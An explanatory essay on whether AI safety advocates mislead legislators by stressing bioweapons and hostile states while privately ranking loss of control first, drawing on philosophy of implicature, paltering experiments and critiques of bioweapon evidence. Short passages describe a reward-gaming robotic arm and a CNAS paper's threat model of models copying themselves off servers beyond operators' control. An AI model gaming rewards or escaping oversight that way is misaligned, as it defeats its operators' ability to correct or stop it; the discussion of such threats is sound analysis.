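# Honesty in AI risk advocacy: arguing from adversaries and weapons while fearing misalignment more

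## What the dispute is about

Some people who lobby governments on AI safety took up the work because they fear that companies will build an AI far more capable than any human and then fail to control it. In meetings with officials, some of them talk instead about hostile states, bioweapons and cyberattacks. Since 2023, members of the AI safety movement have argued publicly over whether this is ordinary tact or misleading.

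An advocate who believes that superintelligence, an AI that outperforms people at practically everything, will probably kill everyone if anyone builds it soon might tell a legislator only that it would be terrible if terrorists used AI to make a bioweapon. Her statement would be true, but it could leave him thinking that AI policy is about keeping dangerous information from dangerous people. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares (2025) gave nearly that remark as an example of what to avoid, and wrote that briefings which stop at bioweapons happen "pretty often". Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for longer than most. He also described a dinner at which he urged the other guests to speak frankly to an elected official. The boldest warning any of them gave was that future AI might help Iranians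 produce nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, and that this could start in as little as three years.

The bioweapon in the first conversation is a case of misuse, which is harm that people deliberately cause with AI. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, so it can cause harm without anyone meaning to. It can happen because developers train modern systems on examples and rewards instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. In one experiment, people watched a robotic arm through a camera and rewarded it when it seemed to grasp an object. The arm learned to put itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu retell the case in *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security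 (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The fear is that a far more capable system with the same defect could lead to loss of control, meaning that people could no longer correct or stop it.

Security framing means presenting AI risk mainly as a matter of hostile states, weapons and national defence. A speaker's private ranking is how she would rank the dangers of AI if asked in confidence. Critics object when a speaker puts loss of control first in her private ranking but leaves it out of her briefing.

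### Four advocates who could give the same briefing

The legislator cannot tell from the words alone what the advocate believes. She may be urging him to fear a bioweapon danger that she does not believe in at all. Specific accusations of this sort are rare, and one of them was directed at a critic of security framing, Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a campaign group that now briefs politicians on extinction. The group once ran a campaign against deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people. In the comments under Alfour's *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told him that the campaign exaggerated the problem. Habryka guessed that ControlAI had run the campaign in bad faith, mostly to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it misled anyone. Habryka admitted that he was guessing at a motive, and outsiders usually have to guess too.

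More often the complaint is about an advocate who believes in the bioweapon danger but ranks it second. What she says is sincere, but the legislator never learns how she ranks the dangers. Her reasons for the choice can be mixed. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026) polled people attending a private summit on existential risk. One respondent wanted more work on the danger that a person or group uses AI to seize permanent power, both because the threat was important and because it was "potentially more legible to politicians and the public". Another wanted the movement to spend less on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies were likely to handle it anyway. An advocate can stress a lesser danger because the listener can act on it, or pass over a serious one because someone else is handling it. Comparing only her ranking with her emphasis would show a mismatch in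 both cases.

Some advocates fear bioweapons most, so when they argue from that risk there is no gap between their argument and their main concern. This view is common. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) recounts privately asking almost every AI leader which risk worries them most, and almost all named a killer pathogen. These leaders are unnamed builders and executives, not campaigners, and they may be more comfortable naming a terrorist's pathogen than a system their own engineers cannot control. But they gave this answer in private, where a critic of security framing might have expected a different one.

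Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They polled 272 AI experts in three anonymous rounds in late 2025, letting panellists see one another's reasons and revise their ratings. If governments and companies took no new precautions, the panel gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, against roughly 17% for misalignment. With cost-effective precautions, the estimates were 12% and 9%. When each expert picked three main concerns, weapons and cyberattacks were also the most common choice, picked by 26.8%.

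The margin is small compared with the uncertainty range around the 21%, which runs from about 15% to 27.5%. The panel's highest figure, 21.5%, was for "dangerous capabilities", a category that covers harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. Axios cited that category in support of the pathogen fear, though it supports the fear of losing control of AI about as well. More importantly, Saeri and colleagues asked about the next five years, and their definition of catastrophe included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. An advocate who expects superintelligence in 2034 and fears extinction could accept all these numbers and still put loss of control first.

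Lastly, the advocate may deny that she is choosing between two subjects, since it is a security breach whether a foreign service steals a powerful model or the model copies itself off its owner's servers. Withers, Kim and Chiu wrote the CNAS paper for readers inclined to think this way. The US Department of Defense had announced in January 2026 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The paper answers in the department's own terms by comparing misalignment with adversarial compromise, in which an enemy tampers with a model. Many of the same tools detect both, and a tampered model may behave much like a misaligned one. However, misalignment can arise in ordinary training with no enemy involved, and greater capability can make it worse. For example, a targeting system that has learned the wrong targets gets better at finding them. Testing can also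 miss misalignment if the wrong goal happens to produce the right behaviour there, so the problem appears only in the field.

They worry most about two kinds of model. The first has the hacking skill to copy itself to outside computers and run there, where its operators would lose most of their power to change it or shut it down. They think national security agencies may face this problem first, because those agencies are the most likely to deploy models with the strongest offensive cyber skills. The second kind helps to build its own successors and could pass its faults on to them. They propose remedies that a defence official would recognise. Red teams should act as a model working against its operators, to test whether the safeguards would catch it. Agencies should consider buying from at least two independent developers. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates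 advanced models for security risks, should also work on alignment.

An advocate who walks a senator through this paper uses security framing and also names misalignment, so the framing does not by itself require silence about the danger she fears most. It can still lead her to understate that danger. Withers, Kim and Chiu dwell on military harms, such as misidentified targets, unintended escalation and unlawful use of intelligence, and an advocate who privately fears extinction would leave out a good deal if she stopped there. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, helped fund the paper, and CNAS states that it keeps sole editorial control. The funding does not show how Withers, Kim and Chiu themselves rank the dangers.

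### The evidence for a gap

Closed meetings leave few transcripts, and people seldom write down which risks they privately fear most. Most of the evidence that advocates argue from one risk in these meetings while fearing another more is therefore testimony, some of it from people with a stake in the answer.

The most telling evidence comes from a governance worker in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023), a published dialogue with Habryka. She accepted that "we're systematically misleading people about how worried we are", because advocates don't focus on their actual concerns and speak of them too calmly. She later added that she meant a harmful effect on what people believe, not unethical intentions. She had moved to Washington and grown more sympathetic to people who work with government. She had also spent about half a year at Conjecture, the AI company whose attack on such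 people prompted the conversation, but she made clear that she disliked its style of advocacy. Her admission is more credible because it went against her own side, though it is still one person's impression of a community.

Soares draws on many conversations, but he is not free to share all the details and can only infer people's motives. He was also promoting a book that argued for bluntness at the time. When told that plenty of people in Washington really do care about AI-enabled bioweapons, he bet that the same people would no longer say bioweapons came first if everyone already agreed that the race to superintelligence was suicidal. That would be a fair test of whether their ranking is sincere, but nobody can run it.

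Alfour makes the broadest claim, that many think tanks almost never plainly mention extinction to policymakers, but he gives no count and names none of them. He also says he received advice from experts, which a commenter said he could not judge without knowing who they were and what they had said. Alfour writes that donors have repeatedly asked him why they should not fund someone else's less awkward project, so his essay is partly a complaint about competitors.

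Surveys come closer to the private half, though not very close. In August 2020, Clarke, ac and jonasschuett (two of the three signed with forum names) surveyed 135 AI safety and governance researchers and received 75 responses, which they reported in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent, and to divide the probability among several causes. The median respondent put 50% in total on three scenarios in which misaligned systems take over or steer the future away from what people value. Misuse and war each had a median between 10% and 12.5%. This is the ranking the critics attribute to the movement. It does not conflict with the later result from Saeri and colleagues, who asked about smaller disasters in a much shorter period.

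The researchers also disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one gave a probability of 70% or more, and the median respondent rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. A randomly chosen respondent might well have ranked misuse or war highest. The researchers also answered before most legislators had any reason to think about AI, and their answers don't show what they told officials, if they spoke to any.

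The summit poll of February 2026 is more recent and came closer to surveying the right people. Its 59 respondents, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment this century was 25%, leaned slightly towards giving *fewer* resources to misaligned AI takeover. On a scale from −2 to +2, the average was −0.14, compared with +0.78 for the danger of humans seizing power with AI. But the organisers asked where additional effort should go, and a person can think a danger is the greatest of all and also think enough people are working on it. The slight lean came almost entirely from respondents who expected human-level AI after 2032. One commenter objected that the guest list covered perhaps 30% of the thinking in the field. *Compiling resources comparing AI misuse, misalignment, and incompetence risk and tractability* looked for work that weighs misuse against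 misalignment and found detailed studies of each, but little that compared them.

This evidence suggests that some advocates stress dangers they fear less than misalignment. It is unknown how many do this, or how often they leave out misalignment altogether.

### Who accuses whom

Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour made the best-known version of the accusation in 2023, against colleagues who avoided outright falsehoods but kept quiet about their real beliefs about AI for tactical reasons. They wrote that hiding beliefs in ways that predictably lead people to believe false things is lying, and they called it cowardice. Soares has since made a milder version of the accusation against friends who helped draft an AI safety bill in California. By 2026 Alfour's targets included think tanks, organisations that test models for dangerous abilities, and government AI safety institutes.

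Outsiders make a related charge that is hard to settle, as the case of the Horizon Institute for Public Service shows. Horizon places technology specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* treated it as a channel for effective altruism, the philanthropic movement from which much AI safety money comes. Horizon told the newspaper that it advances no policy positions and that its fellows span the ideological spectrum. Inside the movement, *Horizon Institute for Public Service is not x-risk-pilled* makes the opposite complaint, that Horizon is not sufficiently convinced that AI could end humanity. Its writer admitted to relying on weak evidence and called Horizon opaque. These accounts of what drives Horizon cannot both be right, and both come from critics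 without inside knowledge of the organisation.

Security language does not identify a speaker as a safety advocate either. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), those who invoke China include investors, Biden administration officials, and AI companies seeking contracts and lighter regulation. A legislator who has heard the argument from all of them has little reason to suspect that a safety advocate means something else by it.

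The critics argue that what a legislator isn't told affects what he will do. If he thinks the danger lies in who holds the model, he will want it in friendly hands, and may want his own country to build it first. But if nobody yet knows how to control such a model, keeping it in friendly hands offers no protection. Soares adds that the tactic damages future credibility, since an advocate who talked only of bioweapons this year will have to come back and explain that everyone may die. *Adversarialness, honesty, attribution*, a comment on how to talk in Washington, argued more broadly that society is entitled to know who advocates are and what they are aiming for, and predicted that concealment would hurt the cause.

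On the other side, lukeprog, in *lukeprog's quick takes*, agreed that people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone should say so loudly and repeatedly, because lack of political will is the greatest obstacle to action. But he doubted how much public argument can achieve while the evidence is unclear and AI failures have killed so few people. He credited other methods with most of the concrete progress he could point to, including the network of government AI safety institutes, the European Union's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI and the export controls on advanced chips.

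## The 2023 dispute over whether omission is lying

In October 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour made their charge against tactful colleagues in a blog post, *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. Both worked at Conjecture and had been talking to AI safety researchers, investors and politicians about halting work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. They wrote that too many of these people gave the same account of how they chose what to say.

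On this account, the advocate thinks it would be good to stop progress towards AGI, but that this isn't feasible, so she will argue for something feasible, even if it falls short of what she wants. She reasons that if she voices a belief outside the Overton window, the range of opinions that respectable people take seriously, officials will listen to her less on the feasible measures too. She will therefore be tactical in what she says, while avoiding outright lies.

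A lobbyist for farmers or hospitals might reason in much the same way. Leahy and Alfour objected to the last step. They considered such tactics lying whenever they predictably leave people with false beliefs, whatever the speaker intends and however it feels to her. They also made a narrower charge against people who say things mainly to mislead others about what they believe, in order to gain influence. The first charge covers even an advocate who keeps quiet and lets people guess wrongly. Setting out to make them guess wrongly, which the narrower charge requires, is much easier to condemn.

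Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to keep building more capable AI only while its safety measures keep up. They claimed that many safety advocates privately thought all AGI progress should already have stopped and that continuing meant a more than 10% chance of everyone dying, yet endorsed these policies far more loudly than they voiced those views. They accused Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), of the "loudest silence". ARC, a research group, had described its version of the policy as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. The post is about advocates who hide what they want done, and it does not mention bioweapons. An advocate who hides which danger she fears most can use the same four steps, with "loss of control" in place of "stopping AGI".

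Leahy and Alfour said the silence was already doing harm. People told them that they were a minority and that most of the field saw an acceptable way to keep scaling, so anyone who called for a stop looked like a crank. The companies racing to build AGI quoted the moderates against them. Leahy and Alfour also expected the habit to spread, because junior staff copy founders and funders, and each lie makes the next more acceptable. They thought that if ARC and a large funder such as Open Philanthropy announced the 10% figure in a press release, staff at the AI companies could repeat it, their leaders could follow, and everyone could then coordinate openly on a safer plan. They conceded that a person who began speaking frankly would lose influence at first. They relied on their own conversations for all this, and did not show that any named person had said one thing in private and another in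 public.

### What the commenters disputed

Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views. He said he had often stated that the risk of catastrophe would be lower if people could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly. He had usually added that this looked costly and politically hard, so such coordination would probably require clearer evidence of danger. If that is right, Leahy and Alfour thought he was concealing an opinion that he had stated with qualifications.

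Others said they sincerely preferred the moderate policy. One, who disclosed that he was friendly with many of the groups under attack, put the chance of disaster at about 35%, but thought well-designed scaling policies, required by a regulator, could bring it below 5%. If he ran the United States, he would slow AI down considerably, but without strong international coordination he would mostly want safety standards of this kind. He also doubted that a pause in building larger models would help much if chips and algorithms kept improving. Someone with these views isn't hiding a wish for a general halt, but he might still mislead an official by endorsing scaling policies without ever mentioning the 35%.

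Another commenter, who had written publicly about scaling policies, said he would gladly press a button that stopped AGI progress for 50 years, but he did not think governments could get the same result with a generic pause. He drew a comparison with climate change, where he thought scientists had helped the cause by saying the danger was real and campaigners had hurt it by pressing scientists to endorse shrinking the economy. He wanted everyone to be frank about the danger of AI, but saw no reason for them all to call for a pause. Seth Herd, also in the comments, described people who think AGI should be shut down, think it can't be, and fear that a failed attempt would make extinction more likely. He said these people do not know what to advocate, and that an honest account of their position would be hard to fit into a short meeting.

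A reader commenting on the copy that Leahy and Alfour posted on the Effective Altruism Forum drew a comparison with the minimum wage. A campaigner might want $20 an hour but argue for $15 because $15 could pass. The reader saw nothing dishonest in this unless the campaigner misrepresented his preference for $20 elsewhere. The comparison is a good defence of advocating second-best policies, since legislators expect people to ask for less than they want, but a weaker defence of giving reasons other than one's main one. Suppose the campaigner wanted $15 mainly because it would push employers to automate, but told the legislator only that it would reduce poverty. The legislator might vote for the bill and then be baffled by the campaigner's later requests.

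The same reader objected to the word "lie". He argued that people already condemn lying, so calling an omission a lie wins the argument by definition. He thought "mislead" would be much fairer. One of Christiano's colleagues at ARC worried that once you accuse someone of bad faith, you can no longer take anything he says at face value, and the two of you can't find out who is right. A third critic objected to the phrase "for personal gain", because most people wouldn't apply it to someone who seeks influence to protect everyone. Alfour answered that some means, such as making money, benefit the person who uses them whatever her final goal is. That is true, but it doesn't show that she chose them for that reason.

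Eli Tyre agreed with nearly everything Leahy and Alfour said except how they framed it, and his comments came closest to addressing the use of security arguments. He had spoken with policy people while helping to evaluate grants, though he stressed that he was far from the work himself. He had the impression that most people who promote AI regulation by pointing to bioweapons believe in that danger. He guessed that many of them fear an AI takeover more, but choose bioweapons because the case is easier to defend. Tyre did not call this lying, but he would if someone asked them directly about takeover and they gave an answer that implied a lower risk than they believed. The silence still worried him, because the people best placed to give officials a serious warning might all decide not to. He also said that established advocates were wary of newcomers who might discredit a policy by presenting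 it clumsily, and he suspected that this put pressure on everyone to sound alike.

Several people thought the accusers had no standing to make the charge. Around the time of the post, a truck was circling London's Parliament Square with a video of Christiano giving his odds of an AI takeover and a slogan against responsible scaling. ControlAI, whose website at first named nobody, had hired the truck. The site later identified its director as Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture. A commenter from ARC asked Leahy and Alfour to disclose any connection they had with the campaign. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, the governance worker who had once been employed at Conjecture wrote that the company itself often left out information, knowing this would mislead people. Habryka recalled there that Alfour had pressed him to delete comments critical of OpenAI, arguing that they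 would make diplomacy with AI companies harder. Habryka and Alfour later discussed the request in a public dialogue, *epistemic range of motion and lesswrong moderation*. These accounts suggest that few people who deal with companies or governments could meet the post's standard, though they don't make its argument wrong.

### A broader definition of lying

Alfour defended the word in a follow-up. He wrote that a person lies when she communicates "anti-information", meaning anything that predictably makes others more wrong about the world or about what she believes. On this definition, people can lie by accident, or even while being as honest as they know how, for example by repeating their group's stock answers to awkward questions. He gave the everyday example of a colleague who missed five self-imposed deadlines in a row, each time promising that the next was certain. He admitted that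 calling the fifth promise a lie was unusual. By "liar" he meant someone with a pattern of misinforming people on some topic, and the word need not describe her character.

He also made exceptions for lying to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding and for bluffing in a game. He also accepted lying to protect your private life, because the public has no right to know whether a famous person is gay. He kept the strictest standard for subjects such as human extinction.

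One reader asked Alfour for his five most controversial political opinions, since withholding them would be lying. The joke is a little unfair given the exception for private life, but it is not obvious whether that exception covers a person's politics. Another asked who has to be able to predict the false belief. If the speaker must, nobody can lie by accident, while a listener who can predict it will discount what he hears and won't be fooled. A third pointed out that professionals hold confidential information that colours many of their opinions, so any answer they give might count as anti-information.

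Alfour conceded a good deal by allowing exceptions. If some silences are innocent and others are lies, silence alone doesn't make someone a liar, and the word "predictably" doesn't tell an advocate which of her silences are lies. That depends on what the listener had good reason to expect from her.

### What a listener may reasonably infer

A commenter on the original post had already argued that Leahy and Alfour needed to temper their claim with the work of Paul Grice, a British philosopher of language. The commenter takes iron supplements once a week but rarely says so, and the people he meets presumably assume that he doesn't take them. Otherwise, he thought, an honest person would have to recite such details all day.

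In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), Grice tried to explain how people mean more than they literally say. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, so they expect her to follow certain maxims. She should give as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires and no more (the maxim of quantity), and she should be relevant (the maxim of relation). An implicature is what listeners infer from her words by assuming that she is cooperating. In Grice's best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy post, and says only that his English is excellent and his attendance regular. The reader needs more than that and assumes the teacher knows more, so he concludes that the student is no good at philosophy.

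Leaving out the iron supplements implies nothing, because no conversation requires mentioning them. But if a legislator at an AI briefing has asked, or plainly wants to know, which dangers should concern him, an advocate who talks for half an hour about bioweapons implies that they are at or near the top of her list. That can mislead him even if everything she says is true. If he has instead asked about a bill to screen orders of synthetic DNA, she can say the same things without implying this, because loss of control would be off the subject.

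Unlike the teacher, who expects the reader to see through the reference, an advocate who hides her ranking hopes the legislator won't see through the briefing. Grice noted that a speaker who quietly breaks a maxim is liable to mislead. He also described how she can avoid this. She can cancel an implicature by denying it, as in "this isn't the danger that worries me most", or opt out by saying openly that there are matters she would rather not discuss. She can also argue from premises she doesn't hold, which John Rawls called arguing from conjecture, if she makes clear that she is doing so.

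None of these takes long, which matters because advocates often cite a lack of time. The governance worker in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* found takeover hard to discuss with officials because so many steps separate it from the policies she recommends. She was often tempted to mention her fear of extinction briefly and then turn to whatever was easiest to follow and still true, usually misuse by foreign adversaries and terrorists. Such a mention could be enough to cancel the implicature, though it would not fix the overly calm tone she also complained about.

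Grice explains how the legislator comes to hold a false belief, but not whether the advocate has done wrong. It is simplest to use *lying* for asserting what one believes to be false in order to be believed, and *misleading* for leading a listener to a false belief, with or without a false statement. Jennifer Saul, another philosopher of language, argued in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that misleading is generally no better than lying, though many people feel that it is. In one of her cases, George cooks dinner in peanut oil for Frieda, who could die from eating peanuts. When she asks whether he has put any peanuts in, he truthfully says no, but his careful wording makes his act no better than a lie.

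Saul disputed the usual defence of misleading, which is that the listener shares the blame because he drew the false conclusion himself. She argued that a victim's carelessness does not excuse the person who exploits it. She allowed exceptions for settings such as a courtroom, where it is the opposing lawyers' job to ask follow-up questions. She also thought that a person who takes care to avoid a false statement may show something good about her character, even if what she does is just as bad as lying.

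Unlike a trial, a private briefing has no opposing counsel, and the legislator may have asked for it because he doesn't know what to ask. So if an advocate intends him to think that bioweapons are her main concern when they are not, Saul's argument supports most of Leahy and Alfour's position, though not their use of the word "lying". It does not support their claim that intentions are irrelevant, because Saul was writing about deliberate deception. An advocate who never considered what her listener would infer was careless rather than deceptive.

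### How people react when they find out

Philosophers test such claims against their own intuitions, which may differ from those of people who have just been misled. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) tested this in experiments in *Artful Paltering*. Paltering means deliberately using true statements to create a false impression. It differs from omission because the palterer actively says something. An advocate palters if she emphasises bioweapons so that a legislator will think they are her main fear. If he already assumes this and she just doesn't correct him, she is misleading him by omission.

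Rogers and colleagues asked 550 people online to imagine selling a used car that had twice failed to start and needed a mechanic. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. One group could admit the faults or claim there had never been any. The other group could admit the faults or palter, by saying that the car drove smoothly and had started without trouble last week at −5 degrees Fahrenheit. A sale earned a $1 bonus. The truth gave a 30% chance of a sale, the palter 60% and the lie 80%. Although lying was more likely to earn the bonus, 71% of those who could palter chose to deceive the buyer, compared with 55% of those who could lie. On a seven-point scale of ethics, the group that could palter rated the palter 4.05, and the group that could lie rated the lie 2.12. Leahy and Alfour had heard advocates say that their tactics did not feel like lying, and the sellers who could palter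 seem to have felt the same.

The next experiment studied the people being misled. Eighty students each negotiated face to face to sell land to a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth far more for commercial development, which the buyer planned. When the student asked about the plans, the buyer told the truth, claimed to be planning homes, or replied that the firm had only ever developed residential property.

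| What the buyer did | Students who believed the plan was commercial | Average price the student would accept | Buyer's honesty once the plan came out (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 5.99 |
| Paltered | 8% | $46.5 million | 2.98 |
| Lied | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.32 |

The palter worked almost as well as the lie. Before the students learned the truth, they trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally. Afterwards, trust fell by 1.85 points for the palterers and 2.24 for the liars on a seven-point scale. Rogers and colleagues found no significant difference between palterers and liars on honesty, but with fewer than 30 students in each group they could easily have missed a modest one. They repeated the comparison online with 155 people who read about the negotiation instead of taking part. These readers rated how unethical each answer was, giving the palter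 4.30 and the lie 4.61, again with no significant difference. Even the truthful answer scored 3.24, perhaps because every reader was told that the buyer had known about a coming zoning change.

In further experiments, people who paltered judged their conduct more moral than their counterparts did. Participants also thought worse of paltering in answer to a direct question than of unprompted paltering.

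Francesca Gino, one of the researchers, has since faced allegations, which she denies, that data in other papers of hers were falsified. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of her four colleagues on this paper recall that she helped to collect data for only one pilot study, and the fourth does not know. That pilot surveyed 184 executives on a negotiation course, of whom 52% said that they paltered in some or most of their negotiations and 21% that they lied outright. These figures deserve less weight than the experiments with the car and the land.

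The experiments also differ from lobbying a legislator. The buyers wanted to make money at the seller's expense, they used true statements to mislead in reply to a direct question, and their deception was exposed beyond doubt. An advocate may sincerely believe that she is helping the legislator, and he may never learn how she ranks the dangers. Separate evidence is needed to show whether the public trusts campaigners less after such a discovery. Still, these results give little support to an advocate who expects "everything I said was true" to protect her if a legislator finds out.

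### What one speaker's silence does to another's credibility

Legislators seldom catch an individual advocate omitting his main worry. They are more likely to hear that people who talk about bioweapons are often worried about something else.

Suppose a listener thinks a speaker is equally likely to rank misalignment or bioweapons first. Speakers who rank bioweapons first talk only about bioweapons 90% of the time. The listener assumes that speakers who rank misalignment first talk only about bioweapons 10% of the time, but they actually do so 60% of the time. In this example, there are 100 speakers of each kind.

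| | What the listener assumes | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Bioweapons-first speakers who talk only of bioweapons | 90 | 90 |
| Misalignment-first speakers who talk only of bioweapons | 10 | 60 |
| All speakers who talk only of bioweapons | 100 | 150 |
| Share of these who rank misalignment first | 10% | 40% |
| Share of these who rank bioweapons first | 90% | 60% |

A speaker talks only about bioweapons. The listener puts the chance that she ranks misalignment first at 10 in 100, or 10%, when the correct figure is 60 in 150, or 40%. He has heard nothing false and has reasoned correctly from his assumptions, but he is wrong about how often people in her position keep quiet. She probably knows that better than he does, which partly answers the reader who asked Alfour who is supposed to predict the false belief.

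If the practice becomes known, a sincere bioweapons specialist can give the same briefing as before, but the listener's belief that she ranks bioweapons first will drop from 90% to 60% through no fault of hers. This is a milder version of the harm Leahy and Alfour described when they wrote that whoever lies shoots "potential allies at random in the back". If the remaining speakers in each group do talk about misalignment, candid advocates lose a little credibility too. A listener who hears someone raise misalignment should now be 80% sure that she ranks it first (40 speakers out of 50), down from 90% (90 out of 100).

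The listener is misled only because of the gap between 10% and 60%. Had he assumed 60%, he would not have been misled about anyone's ranking of the dangers, just as a legislator who hears a demand for $15 an hour knows that the campaigner may want more. But he would have learned less from each briefing. If misalignment-first speakers kept quiet 90% of the time, as often as the specialists do, he would learn nothing from a talk about bioweapons about which danger the speaker feared most.

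### Four questions to ask of each case

Whether an advocate has misled someone therefore can't be read off her words. It takes four questions to find out.

1. What does the speaker believe, including how she ranks the dangers?
2. What does the listener infer from what she says, given what he asked and what he knows about people like her?
3. Would the difference between the two change his decision?
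4. If he asked her directly, would she answer truthfully?

Answering the first question is enough to dismiss some accusations. The commenter who sincerely preferred scaling policies to a general halt was not hiding a wish for a halt, and a specialist who fears bioweapons most can talk only about bioweapons without being dishonest. Asking the second keeps critics from treating every omission as an implied claim.

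The third question is there because most of the true things people leave out don't matter. An advocate's private fear of misalignment probably changes nothing for a legislator deciding whether to fund better detection of disease outbreaks. But it may be the most important thing she could tell him if he is deciding whether advanced AI is safe as long as only his government and its trusted contractors have it.

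The fourth is Tyre's standard, which people found hard to apply even to a public hearing. At a Senate committee in 2023, Senator Gary Peters mentioned catastrophic projections about AGI and asked what risk it posed and how likely that was to matter soon. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government, answered "I don't know". He said it was hard to tell whether AGI was nearer or farther than people thought, and recommended independent testing and closer tracking of computing power. In the comments under Leahy and Alfour's post, Habryka thought the answer did not fit his best guess at Matheny's beliefs. Arthur Conmy watched the recording and objected that the senator had ended by asking about timing, so Matheny was expressing uncertainty about that. Another commenter replied that Matheny had let two other witnesses play down apocalyptic risk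 just beforehand, and called this hiding, not lying. Conmy then agreed that it looked like a deliberate choice not to discuss the risk. Nobody in the exchange knew what Matheny privately believed, so they could not say whether "I don't know" was evasive or accurate.

An advocate's willingness to answer truthfully if asked is not enough to clear her of misleading a listener, because he won't think to ask unless he already suspects something. If she fears misalignment most, sees that he thinks bioweapons are her main concern, and knows the truth might change his vote, she has misled him even if she would have told him everything at his first question. If she would have dodged the question, he had no way to learn the truth from her.

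## Bioweapons as the leading example

An advocate can be open about which danger she fears most and still misinform a legislator by making that danger sound better established than it is. In 2023, people who worried about AI safety faced this complaint over open-weight models. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can download and run it. Anyone can also cheaply retrain it until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot take the weights back. The worry was that a capable enough open model could help a terrorist make a pathogen, step by step.

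Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a broader version of the argument to US senators that July. He testified that current AI systems could fill in some of the harder steps in making a biological weapon, but "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that in two or three years AI systems would fill in all of them if nobody added safeguards. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI then argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly, and gave help with bioweapons as one of their main reasons.

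### The missing comparison with a search engine

In November 2023, 1a3orn, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, checked the citations on biological risk in Seger's paper and concluded in *Propaganda or Science* that they gave "an illusion of evidence".

1a3orn argued that there should be evidence both that a model gives people information they could not easily find online or in a textbook, and that a lack of information is what stops them from making a bioweapon. If 99.9% of the difficulty lay elsewhere, a model that supplied all the missing knowledge would remove only 0.1% of it. 1a3orn compared this to atomic bombs, where refined uranium is harder to get than the physics.

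None of the cited work passed. The best of it came from Anthropic, which had spent more than 150 hours testing its models with biosecurity experts. Anthropic judged that a model without safeguards could speed up misuse compared with the internet alone, though probably only slightly at the time. But it published this judgement without the data, so outsiders could not tell whether anyone had spent a similar amount of time testing a search engine. In an overview, Jonas Sandbrink speculated about how chatbots might have helped past weapons programmes, but left open whether they teach the relevant knowledge any better than a search engine does.

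In the most cited experiment, Soice and colleagues had students without graduate training in science ask chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots gave relevant answers, but no comparison group used web searches, and Soice and colleagues did not discuss how much of the information was already easy to find. The Center for AI Safety nevertheless cited this work to support the claim that chatbots can give step-by-step instructions for creating deadly pathogens.

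While 1a3orn was writing, Gopal and colleagues published a second experiment, on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. People with some knowledge of biology used a version with its safeguards removed and found several, but not all, of the pieces of information on the researchers' checklist. This experiment also lacked a comparison group that used only a search engine. Gopal and colleagues answered that their concern was ease of access, since a chatbot saves people from searching through many pages. 1a3orn pointed out that one could have said the same of Google when it was new, and few people would have banned it for that reason.

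A footnote can imply more evidence than the cited papers contain. A legislative aide who sees two papers cited after a sentence about models that can "materially assist" the development of biological weapons will assume that somebody has tested whether they can. Seger and colleagues wrote only that dangerous models "may include" such models. An aide could easily miss that qualification, and would have to read the cited papers to learn that neither reports a test of the comparison that mattered.

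### How the researchers and their defenders replied

One of Gopal's co-authors conceded in the comments that a search-only group, which the team had considered and decided against, would have made the study much more rigorous. The co-author also agreed that the results did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts, but stood by the claim about future models. The co-author described a good chatbot as a cheap expert that can answer the questions a new student would take to a senior colleague, and asked whether sceptics would also bet that chatbots would make almost no difference to pharmaceutical research over the next three to ten years.

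The same skills serve both harmless and harmful purposes. 1a3orn replied that this overlap also weakens the case against open models in particular. Most of a novice's questions sound innocent, so a closed model would answer them too.

Several defenders said that 1a3orn had treated a paper about future models as if it were about existing ones. Seger and colleagues had said in a footnote that they were not claiming existing models were too risky, or making predictions about the next generation. 1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to this. But elsewhere in the paper, Seger and colleagues called it prudent to assume that the next generation could be capable enough to pose extreme risks, which is hard to reconcile with making no predictions. One of Seger's co-authors accepted the criticism of the biological literature they had cited and of how strongly they had put their case. A commenter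 also reported that one of the researchers behind the Llama 2 experiment had recently claimed that the model's release had already harmed everyone on Earth, which nothing in the experiment supported.

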